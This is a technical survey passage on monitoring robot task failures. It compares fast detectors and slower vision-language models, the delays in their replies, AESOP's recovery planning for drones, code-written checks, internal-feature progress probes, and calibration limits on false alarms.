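The last two rows follow from how FIDeL matches frames. It accepts a frame that resembles any moment of the demonstrations, so a robot frozen in a normal pose keeps matching the same moment. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the order of actions, using the button task as an example. A VLM that follows the whole rollout on a schedule, with the elapsed time in its prompt, doesn't depend on the fast detector for these cases.

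The AND rule therefore suits failures that clearly change the fast detector's score but resemble harmless events. These failures include spills, dropped tools and foreign objects in a changing scene. The rule needs a fast detector that rarely misses them. The OR rule suits failures that only one detector can recognise, provided both have low false-alarm rates.

The consequences of each error also matter. For FIPER, Römer and colleagues recommend the OR rule where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment. They point out that in a warehouse, a misplaced object is often harmless, while a person has to check every false alarm.

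A team that expects both kinds of failure could have the VLM review the image detector's flags and also check progress on a schedule. The scheduled checks could catch failures the detector doesn't flag, but they would also add false alarms to those that remain after review, so the team would have to divide its false-alarm target between the two.

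## What the robot does while the slow model is still reasoning

In 2024, Agia and colleagues found that GPT-4o took an average of 14.0 seconds to reply when used as Sentinel's VLM. The robot keeps moving during that wait, and the box-closing task lasts only 24 seconds.

### Sentinel's detection times leave out the reply

In the box tests where most failures were erratic, STAC raised an alarm 7.2 seconds into the rollout on average for boxes of familiar sizes, and GPT-4o did so at 21.2 seconds. For unfamiliar sizes, the averages were 14.7 and 21.0 seconds. Agia and colleagues ran both detectors on recorded rollouts and noted the time step at which each first reported a failure, so GPT-4o's times mark when it was queried. A "failure" verdict on the query at 23.2 seconds counts as a detection at 23.2 seconds, although the reply would arrive at about 37 seconds.

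With a 14-second reply, even the query at second 11.2 would return at 25.2, after the time limit. This changes how to read Sentinel's results. In the box test with mainly task-progress failures, STAC missed 16 of the failures that the VLM caught. If every reply took 14 seconds, all 16 alarms would come too late to stop the attempt, and the monitor would catch 65% of failures in time instead of 96%. (Replies vary, so a fast answer to the first query could still arrive before the limit.)

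The cloth task leaves less time for a reply. It lasts about 13 seconds, and Claude's majority vote made all its detections at second 12, so a reply would have to arrive within about a second, before the task ends. A later reply can still keep the robot from starting its next job as if the object were covered.

### When to send the query

Suppose the monitor queries the VLM every P seconds and each reply takes R seconds. A failure that becomes visible between two queries waits P/2 seconds on average for the next one, so the average delay is

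P/2 + R,

and the longest is P + R. With Sentinel's two queries 12 seconds apart and R = 14, the average delay is 20 seconds. Querying every 0.8 seconds, as often as STAC runs, would reduce it only to 14.4 seconds, with 17 or 18 requests in progress at once and many more chances of a false alarm. Once R is larger than P, only a faster reply helps much.

Newer models aren't necessarily faster. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots run by general-purpose models, reports that one call to a large model can still take tens of seconds. If the model has to call tools before it answers, the delay is roughly the number of calls multiplied by the time for each, including network time. Smaller models are faster. The VLM in *IntentNav* (2026), which steers a wheeled robot, takes 1.28 seconds on a laptop the robot carries.

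The table shows the latest time in the 24-second box task at which a query to each model could be sent and still be useful. The times come from different hardware and inputs, so they are useful as a guide to scale but not for ranking the models.

| Model | Average reply | Latest useful query |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 0.25 s | 23.8 s |
| Guardian, answering directly | 0.7 s | 23.3 s |
| *IntentNav*'s VLM | 1.3 s | 22.7 s |
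| Qwen3-VL-8B, in Park and colleagues' test | 2.3 s | 21.7 s |
| Guardian, writing out its reasoning | 4.3 s | 19.7 s |
| GPT-4o, in Sentinel | 14.0 s | 10.0 s |

At second 10, the robot should still be working, so a query sent then comes when it is hardest to tell slow progress from failure. A small model given 23 seconds of video may therefore be more useful than a better one given only 10. A team should also allow extra time for replies, because many take longer than the average.

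Another approach is to send the query before the robot needs the answer. *IntentNav* queries its VLM when the robot is half a metre from its current waypoint, or after five seconds if that comes sooner, and the robot keeps driving while it waits. At speeds below about 0.4 metres per second, an average reply arrives before the robot reaches the waypoint.

### How AESOP flags an unusual scene

A drone can crash long before a large model finishes reasoning. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a monitor designed for this case. As in FIDeL, a fast detector flags something unusual and a slower model determines whether it matters. AESOP also plans the robot's motion so that the robot can still reach safety once the slower model has finished.

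The fast detector works on text. An object detector lists what the camera sees, for example "a drone on the red box", and the program puts the list into a short description of the robot and its task. A small language model, MPNet, turns the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. AESOP compares this embedding e with the stored embeddings eᵢ of scenes in which the robot worked reliably. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

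s = −maxᵢ cos(e, eᵢ),

where the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and smaller for less similar ones. A scene identical to a stored one scores −1.

The threshold is a quantile of the stored scenes' scores, usually the 95th percentile. AESOP scores each stored scene against all the others, because every scene would otherwise match itself perfectly. If the threshold is −0.90, a new scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.82 scores −0.82, which is above the threshold and triggers a flag.

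This threshold allows about one flag in every 20 normal observations, but that rate is a poor guide to how many flights will contain one. Sinha and colleagues suggest conformal prediction as a later improvement. False flags do less harm here than in Sentinel, though, because the drone slows down and queries the slow model instead of ending the attempt.

On the drone's onboard computer, the object detector takes 25 milliseconds and MPNet takes 28, so the pair can run almost 19 times a second. GPT-3.5 Turbo, writing out its reasoning, takes 3.1 seconds through the cloud, and GPT-4 takes 18.9. MPNet was also more accurate on text scenarios for an air taxi, classifying 93% correctly as normal or anomalous, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with reasoning. However, MPNet's stored scenes included nearly every normal kind of object, an advantage GPT-4 did not have.

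After a flag, the larger model receives the description and a list of possible recoveries. It returns 0 to continue the task, or the number of a recovery, such as landing in a field.

### Keeping several ways out

AESOP's planner needs one or more *recovery regions*, which are sets of states where the robot can safely stay indefinitely. For example, a drone that has landed in an empty field is in a recovery region. The planner also needs K, an upper limit on the larger model's reply time, and a longer planning horizon T.

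At every step during normal flight, the planner computes one plan towards the goal and one recovery plan for each region it is keeping in reach. The plans have to meet three conditions:

- Each recovery plan ends in its own region within the horizon T.
- All the recovery plans are identical for the first K steps.
- The plan towards the goal starts with the same action as the recovery plans.

The drone carries out that first action and then plans again, a method called model predictive control. Until the fast detector raises a flag, the drone only has to make sure its next move leaves a recovery available. Once a flag is raised, K and T start counting down, and the drone follows a path that keeps every remaining recovery possible until the slow model's reply arrives.

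In a one-dimensional example, T = 4 seconds, K = 1.5 seconds and the drone flies at 2.5 metres per second, as in one of the simulated flights. Suppose this is its top speed, and it can speed up or brake at 3 metres per second squared. When the flag comes, a field is 2 metres behind the drone and a car park is 3 metres ahead.

If the drone flies on without accounting for the model's delay, it covers 3.75 metres before the reply. It then needs another metre to stop, which puts it 6.8 metres past the field with 1.7 seconds left. In that time it can move only 2.1 metres, so it can still turn back to the car park but can't reach the field, even if the model chooses it.

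If the drone brakes at once, it stops after one metre and hovers until the 1.5-second mark. The field is then 3 metres behind it and the car park 2 metres ahead. It can cover about 4.2 metres in the remaining 2.5 seconds, so it can reach either one.

A slower model leaves the planner fewer options. With K = 3 seconds, only one second remains after the reply, enough to move 0.75 metres from a standstill. No waiting point is that close to both regions, so the planner would have to give up one region or use a longer horizon. GPT-4o takes 14 seconds to reply, and a drone that kept flying would travel 35 metres in that time.

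### What the theorem covers

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can find at least one recovery at the start, then:

1. the robot always respects its limits on motion and position;
2. at least one recovery is always possible;
3. if the larger model chooses a recovery, the robot is in the corresponding region within T + 1 steps of the flag, and stays there.

The proof reuses the plan from the previous step. If that recovery plan worked, the robot can drop the action it has just taken and add one at the end that keeps it inside the region, so a valid plan also exists at the next step. After a flag, the rest of the old plan still works, with K and T each one step shorter.

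This guarantees only that a way out exists. The drone will still land on a burning pad if the fast detector misses the fire, because nothing then triggers a query to the larger model, or if the larger model judges the fire harmless. The proof also assumes that the drone moves exactly as the planner predicts and that the recovery regions are safe. In the hardware tests, air pushed back by the ground disturbed a landing because the planner's model did not include this effect.

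The limit K is also an estimate. For the hardware tests, Sinha and colleagues timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo and set K to the 95th percentile, 4.3 seconds. About one reply in 20 should therefore take longer. They saw no late replies during the tests, but they sent few queries. Over 20 independent queries, the chance of at least one late reply would be 64%.

They don't say what the robot should do when time runs out. The proof shows that every recovery available when the flag was raised is still reachable when K expires, so the program could commit to a default region at that point, such as a holding zone. The drone would then reach safety even if the reply never came, though it might give up a task it could have finished.

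Choosing a model involves a trade-off between K and decision quality. On unusual scenes from the air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 with reasoning called for a recovery in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning did so in 82% and 28%, but it replied six times as fast.

### The drone and driving experiments

Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two other planners in 500 simulated drone flights, each with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment. All three planners used the same detectors, and the drone's speed was at most 1.5 metres per second along each axis.

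| Planner | Reached the region the model chose |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the reply | 15% |
| Keeps recovery plans but ignores the reply time | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

Recovery plans alone helped little. In one flight, the second planner had plans for some grassy areas when it queried the model. While it waited for the answer, the drone flew on and the planner switched to plans for other regions. The model then chose the grass, which the drone could no longer reach, and the drone crashed.

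The theorem predicts AESOP's 100% result when its assumptions hold, so the test mainly shows how much worse the other planners do. It doesn't measure whether the model chose the right region. The assumed K of 1.5 seconds is also optimistic. It comes from another study's GPT-4 response times, but GPT-4 with reasoning took more than 12 times as long in the hardware measurements.

The real drone flew more slowly, at less than 1 metre per second, with a horizon of 10 seconds. Its task was to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the box, it pulled back, waited for the reply and landed on a blue box instead. When both boxes were occupied, it went to a holding zone. A keyboard on the floor also triggered a flag, but GPT-3.5 Turbo judged it harmless, so the drone sped up again and landed on the red box. These were demonstrations, and no success rates were given.

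The driving experiments tested only detection, without a planner or the slow model's reply time. A simulated car encountered misleading objects such as a stop sign printed on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights.

| Detector | Anomalies flagged | Normal scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet, object descriptions | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral, object descriptions | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-4V with reasoning, images | 89% | 10% |
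| CLIP, images | 86% | 5% |
| Mistral, unfamiliar routes | 96% | 19% |
| CLIP, unfamiliar routes | 99% | 57% |

Mistral, the best detector here, is about 64 times the size of MPNet and takes 0.32 seconds per embedding on the drone's computer, so it could check only about three scenes a second. Its results also depend on accurate object descriptions. Sinha and colleagues got these by removing the object detector's false detections and adding the objects it missed. Without these corrections, Mistral's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%, partly because the object detector described real stop signs as pictures of stop signs.

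The last row shows the same problem as the box tests. CLIP compares images directly, and it flagged more than half of the normal views on roads missing from its stored scenes. With AESOP, a car using this detector would keep slowing down on ordinary streets while the slow model checked them.

### Why a robot arm may have nowhere safe to wait

Many manipulation tasks don't need AESOP's planner. If the box-closing arms stop beside a half-folded lid, nothing changes while the VLM reasons. Sinha and colleagues note that earlier work with language models mostly relied on tasks like this, where the timing of the robot's actions hardly matters.

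If the fast detector raises a flag while the robot is pouring coffee and the robot holds still, the coffee keeps flowing. A pose with the pot tilted is therefore not a recovery region, even though the arm could hold it indefinitely. Holding still is also unsafe when a soldering iron is resting on a circuit board or a cup is slipping out of the gripper. In these cases the robot has to act to become safe, for example by tilting the pot back, which itself takes skill and time.

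The planner also needs to predict what each action will do. A few equations of motion are enough for a drone, but a learned policy that handles cloth or liquid usually comes without a model that predicts the effects of its actions. AESOP's method could guarantee that the arms reach a retracted pose, but not that the coffee stays in the pot.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct intervention can be worthless if it takes too long to compute. If the robot can't undo a step, it is better to query the slow model before the step starts, as Yuan and colleagues' method does.

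### Pause, slow down or carry on

Dong and colleagues found that papers rarely specify what the robot does while the slow model reasons. The robot can pause, slow down, or continue under the fast detector's monitoring, and each option has a drawback.

Pausing is simple, but it slows the robot down if it happens often. In *LiveVLN* (2026), a navigation robot that stopped to wait for its model spent 30.5% of its time waiting, and 94.9% of inference rounds interrupted its motion. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), Lai, Zhong and colleagues compared ways of connecting VLMs to simulated robots. On a set of memory tasks, episodes took 31 to 35 seconds when the robot ran code that a VLM had written in advance, and 43 to 327 seconds when it called the VLM along the way. They recommend letting the code handle routine feedback and calling the VLM only when a check in the code detects a stall or failure.

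Pausing to query the slow model only after the fast tier raises a flag saves a lot of time. Suppose each pause lasts 14 seconds. Two scheduled checks would add 28 seconds to every 24-second box rollout. If the fast tier instead triggered one pause in 5% of successful rollouts, the average delay across successful rollouts would be 0.7 seconds. But under this AND rule, the slow model checks only what the fast tier flags, so a robot that smoothly folds the wrong lid would probably never pause.

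Slowing down suits robots that can't stop, and AESOP's drone does it automatically because it can reach more places at a lower speed. With a learned policy, slowing down can raise STAC's score, because if the arms cover only half the planned distance, the next action chunk will probably disagree with the previous one. A team that slows or pauses the robot during queries should therefore do the same when it collects calibration rollouts.

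With Sentinel, the robot keeps moving while the slow model reasons. STAC still checks for erratic motion, so the robot is exposed mainly to failures that STAC can't detect. *NavGPT-3*, a 2026 navigation system described by Dong and colleagues, also keeps the robot moving. It runs reasoning, motion and monitoring as separate processes and can interrupt the motion when something sudden happens.

Many simulators pause while the model computes, which can hide the danger of letting a robot keep moving during that time. Dong and colleagues' RT-Safe test compares a paused world with one that keeps running. Robots controlled by large models completed about as many tasks in both, 91.3% paused and 94.1% running. But in the running world, collisions rose more than twelvefold, and the share of attempts completed without a safety incident fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. The effect of delay should be smaller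 in a two-tier monitor, because the slow model only judges the robot's behavior, whereas in those tests it steered the robot. Sentinel's tests on recorded rollouts don't measure how much smaller, because no alarm had to arrive in time to stop the robot.

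## Monitors that judge task progress without calling a VLM at runtime

A VLM's reply time doesn't matter if the VLM runs only before the robot moves. It can write the checks in advance or label recordings to train a smaller monitor. A monitor can also estimate progress from the policy's internal features, without a separate VLM. Papers on these designs often overstate the savings by citing the computation needed to run a VLM continuously. Agia queried Sentinel's VLM only twice per rollout and never made the robot wait for it.

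### Checks written as code

*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) uses GPT-4o to write a short program for each step of a task. If the robot has to carry a pan of bread to the stove, GPT-4o first lists what must stay true on the way (the bread is in the pan, the pan is level) and what must be true at the end (the pan is above the stove). A segmentation model finds the relevant parts in two camera views and reduces them to a few points in 3D. GPT-4o then writes code that uses those points to check the conditions, for example by raising an alarm if the pan tilts more than 15 degrees. While the robot moves, a tracker follows the points and the code runs without further calls to GPT-4o. If a check fails, the robot stops and GPT-4o uses the reason for the failure to make a new plan.

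A monitor for the box-closing robot could check that the back lid stays still until both side lids are flat. This would catch the wrong-lid failure as soon as the back lid moved, whereas Sentinel's VLM made most of its detections just before the time limit.

Zhou and colleagues compared their monitor with DoReMi, which repeatedly queries a VLM about the current image. The table shows how often the robot completed the task.

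| Task | No monitor | DoReMi | Code-as-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks that often drop, simulated | 22% | 77% | 88% |
| Sweeping half of the blocks, simulated | 0% | 17% | 75% |
| Pouring tea, simulated | 18% | 0% | 40% |
| Placing objects that someone moves or removes, real | 0% | 74% | 95% |

In the tea task, the robot did worse with DoReMi than with no monitor, because the VLM could not judge the teapot's tilt from one image. But single images are a weak test of a runtime VLM, as GPT-4o's results in Sentinel's box test showed. Zhou and colleagues also didn't measure detection accuracy, arguing that the metric doesn't apply to code that runs continuously. They could have counted false alarms and misses per rollout, as other studies do.

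Zhou and colleagues call the method "open-set" because GPT-4o writes new checks for each scene, but the code checks only what GPT-4o listed. If the list omits a cup beside the pan, the robot can knock the cup over without setting off an alarm. The checks also depend on good tracking. With one camera view instead of two, success on a book-shelving task fell from 65% to 40%.

### Learning which relationships matter

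Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026), in *RAFAIL*, use VLMs only to annotate successful demonstrations:

1. One VLM lists the objects that matter, and a program forms every pair, such as gripper and cup or cup and bowl.
2. Another VLM compares short clips from the demonstrations. For each pair, it judges in which clip the relationship matters more, and it also judges which clip is further along in the task.
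3. Small networks turn these comparisons into scores for every frame, and the policy learns to predict the scores along with its actions.
4. On the robot, a tracker follows the objects, and a separate detector for each pair measures how unusual their relationship is for this stage of the task.

The monitor raises an alarm only if a pair is both unusual and important at that moment. For instance, an unusual distance between cup and bowl matters when the robot is pouring, but not while it is reaching for the cup. This is the same AND rule, with a learned importance score in place of the VLM's review.

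Schneider and colleagues recorded 12 demonstrations for each of three real tasks: placing an object in a bowl, standing up a fallen cup and pouring a ball from a cup. They then tested the monitor on 178 rollouts with unfamiliar object positions and background objects.

| Monitor | Failures caught, of 135 | False alarms, of 43 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFAIL | 79 | 5 | 73.4% |
| RAFAIL without the importance score | 116 | 30 | 58.1% |
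| FIPER's uncertainty score, the best alternative | 63 | 7 | 65.2% |

The importance score removed 25 false alarms but also 37 correct ones. On the pouring task, it removed five correct alarms and no false ones. RAFAIL did worst at placing the object in the bowl, where it caught only a third of the failures. Schneider and colleagues note that the detector can classify small position errors as normal and can't detect contact forces or objects missing from the list.

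With only 12 demonstrations, the conformal thresholds give little protection against false alarms. Even if a team held out all 12 for calibration, the lowest false-alarm rate it could guarantee for one pair would be 1/13, or 7.7%. For three pairs with separate thresholds, the guaranteed rates would add up to 23%.

RAFAIL doesn't read the policy's internal features, but it needs two extra outputs from the policy, so a team can't simply attach the monitor to a finished policy. Each alarm comes with a partial explanation, the pair that triggered it. This pair matched a person's annotation in 93% of the detected failures on the placing task and 68% to 69% on the other tasks.

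### Comparing the policy's own progress with the expected pace

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use no VLM beyond the one from which the policy, π0.5, was built. They take the activations z of one layer, averaged over the input, and fit a linear model to successful demonstrations. In a demonstration of T steps, the target at step t is the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T. The monitor's score is

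s = (w·z + b) − (1 − t/μ),

where w and b are the fitted weights and μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If successes take 20 seconds on average, 40% of the task should remain at second 12. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if that exceeds the threshold.

The simulated test covered six tasks and 600 rollouts, half of them failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe with SAFE, which also uses the policy's features but trains on failures, and with Robometer, the VLM that estimates progress from video. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, first for separating failed rollouts from successful ones and then for separating moments after a failure from all others.

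| Monitor | Trained on failures from these tasks | Whole rollouts | Single moments | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | no | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.03 ms |
| SAFE, simpler version | yes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.12 ms |
| Robometer, as released | no | 0.78 | 0.67 | 550 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | yes | 0.92 | 0.83 | 550 ms |

The probe classifies whole rollouts almost as well as the monitors that had seen failures, but it falls well short of them at identifying the moment of failure. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it had caught 19% of failures halfway through the rollout, compared with 34% for the fine-tuned Robometer. The probe is far faster, but this is a limited advantage because even Robometer could check the box-closing robot once per action chunk.

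The score contains t/μ and so rises as time passes, which means elapsed time may account for part of the result, as it can with STAC's running sum. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare their probe with a detector that only counts time. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for MIND, another monitor based on internal features. A rule that raised an alarm once a rollout had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones did so 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for MIND.

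### Where internal features and visual progress differ

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested on six real tasks, each with ten failures and ten successes. The values below are for single moments. The FAIL-Detect column is for a version that measures how unusual the policy's features are.

| Task | Progress Probe | Robometer, fine-tuned | Robometer, as released | FAIL-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
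| Putting a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Lifting one of two spoons | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Moving an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Moving an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Pouring coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The published averages are 0.78 for the probe, 0.75 for the fine-tuned Robometer and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. The plain means of these rows are 0.72, 0.70 and 0.76, which would put FAIL-Detect first. The published averages may differ because they pool the moments from all tasks. The claim that the probe beats every alternative on the real robot therefore depends on how the scores are averaged.

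The probe does worst on the coffee-bean task. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill even when the robot's actions are normal, and that a few spilled beans barely change the policy's activations. That would explain a value near 0.5, but 0.26 means that the score tended to be lower after a spill than before it. Perhaps the activations after a robot tips out its beans resemble those near the end of a successful attempt, wherever the beans landed. Their explanation also doesn't account for why the probe reached 0.84 on this task when they left it out of training. With only ten failures, some of the difference between the two results may be chance.

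Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude from the variation between tasks that internal features and visual progress provide complementary signals. The block and coffee-bean rows suggest this too, but nobody has combined the two signals and measured the gain. Combining them would help only if the two monitors miss different rollouts of the same task. Adding a second signal can also make some detections worse. In *VLA-Scope*, adding the instruction text to the first camera image raised the number of unfamiliar instructions detected from 18 to 170 out of 200, but lowered the number of unfamiliar layouts detected from 133 to 122.

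The evidence of redundancy is clearer when a team has recorded failures of its own policy. Liu and colleagues compared ReAP's current-image detector, a small network on top of a general-purpose image model, with a Robometer fine-tuned on the same rollouts. The small detector's balanced accuracy was 74.4% with OpenVLA and 83.8% with π0, compared with 73.9% and 83.1% for Robometer, and it took 10 milliseconds instead of 109. Robometer had given some of the failed rollouts high progress scores. Its much larger network and broader training did not improve accuracy on these simulated tasks.

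Bhardwaj and colleagues also fitted the same linear probe to PaliGemma, the VLM underneath π0.5. The probe separated failed from successful rollouts with an area of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5. This suggests that most of the signal in the policy's features comes from the VLM, which had never learned to control a robot. Learning to predict actions seems to have added the rest, since probes on Robometer's features, which come from robot video without actions, scored only 0.61 before fine-tuning and 0.81 after.

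### Limiting false alarms and misses together

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* introduces VLA-TuG, a small recurrent network that reads a VLA's features, outputs a failure score, and predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming. To label the training data, Gemini 3.5 Flash watches each failed rollout and marks the kind of failure and the moment the mistake becomes apparent, for about a cent per failure. This is easier than monitoring at runtime because Gemini sees the complete video and the rollout is already known to have failed.

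VLA-TuG learns only from the part of a failed rollout before the marked moment, and an alarm counts as a detection only if it comes by then. (Huang and colleagues' rule was the reverse, so the same alarm could pass one test and fail the other.)

To limit misses as well as false alarms, VLA-TuG uses a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which checks each candidate threshold against a limit on false alarms and a limit on late or missed detections. The calculation is the one used for GPT-4o's ten clean rollouts, but stricter: a threshold passes only if results as good as those observed would have a chance of at most 0.25% if the true error rate were at the limit, for both kinds of error. (The procedure allows a 10% risk of accepting a bad threshold and divides it among 40 searches.) This sets the minimum amount of data:

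| Limit on the error rate | Rollouts needed if none produces an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 117 |
| 10% | 57 |
| 20% | 27 |

The team needs this many successes for the limit on false alarms and the same number of failures for the limit on misses. Ordinary conformal calibration needs only 19 successes for a 5% target, but its guarantee is weaker.

In the main simulated tests, each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. With a 10% limit on false alarms, even 90 successes allow only one false alarm, and the procedure found no acceptable threshold in any of 14 runs. With a 20% limit, it could guarantee early detection of at least 35% of failures in only seven of the runs. In the other seven it returned no threshold, so the team would at least learn of the problem before deployment.

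In those seven runs, the false-alarm rate on familiar tasks was 10% and the early-detection rate was 58%. On unseen tasks, which the guarantee doesn't cover, the rates were 16% and 37%, and the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit in five of the seven runs. The real-robot tests had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration. Even with no false alarms among 14 successes, the procedure can't certify a false-alarm limit below 35%.

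From the two limits, one can calculate the smallest share of alarms that should be real. If a share π of rollouts fail, at least β of the failures trigger an early alarm and at most α of the successes trigger one, that share is at least

πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α].

With the limits above and the 58% failure rate implied by the published bound, at least 71% of alarms would be real. If the policy failed in 5% of rollouts, that guaranteed minimum would fall to 8%.

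### What the alarm can explain

A Progress Probe can show only that the robot is behind schedule. VLA-TuG predicts the kind of failure, which is more useful in principle, but on unseen simulated tasks its top prediction was correct only 20% to 26% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

MIND gives the fullest explanation of failures from the policy's features. It splits the policy's activations into many sparse features and names those that reliably occur with something recognisable, such as the gripper being near the bowl or about to close. When the monitor raises an alarm, it lists the named features that contributed most, and a text-only language model turns the list into a note. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, the note can report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early, whereas a camera would show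 only the gripper closing on nothing.

With π0.5 in simulation, restricting the monitor to named features did not make detection worse. The area under the ROC curve was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations, and false alarms fell from 6% to 3%. But the notes were right about the kind of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and in three of the eight that Ahmed and colleagues could score on a real stove task. The notes describe what the policy represented, which can differ from what happened. In some real attempts, features for holding a pot lid became active although the robot had never grasped it.

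### Which monitors faced a runtime VLM

| Monitor | Needs access to the policy | Needs recorded failures | Runtime VLM it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-as-Monitor | no | no | DoReMi, on single images |
| RAFAIL | two extra outputs | no | none |
| Progress Probes | internal features | no | Robometer |
| VLA-TuG | internal features | yes | none |
| MIND | internal features | yes | none |
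| ReAP's image detector | no | yes | Robometer, fine-tuned |

None of these studies includes a general-purpose VLM like Sentinel's, which uses a task description and the elapsed time to judge the video so far. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested STAC, which scored 0.48 on whole simulated rollouts, but STAC is only Sentinel's fast tier. Their results and those of Liu and colleagues show that a small monitor can match Robometer on tasks for which a team already has recordings, but not that it can replace a VLM given a new instruction and no recordings to learn from.

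A runtime VLM can also monitor any policy, whereas a probe needs new weights for each one. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter VLM that takes only camera images and the instruction as input, so it works with scripted skills as well as learned policies. Training used 25 hours of unlabeled robot recordings, then 52 or 100 rollouts in which people had marked the current phase, failures and completion.

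With 52 labeled rollouts, RoboMonitor identified the current phase 93% of the time, compared with 89% for a Robometer given the same labels. Robometer was better at detecting failures. Its average precision, the share of alarms that are correct averaged over thresholds, was 59%, compared with 46% for RoboMonitor. RoboMonitor reached 72% with 100 rollouts, so a VLM may need many labels too. In a system that could retry failed steps, the robot completed 35 of 40 real packing trials, and Ajith and colleagues saw no unnecessary retries. All four test tasks were in the labeled training data, so these results don't show how well the monitor would handle a new task.
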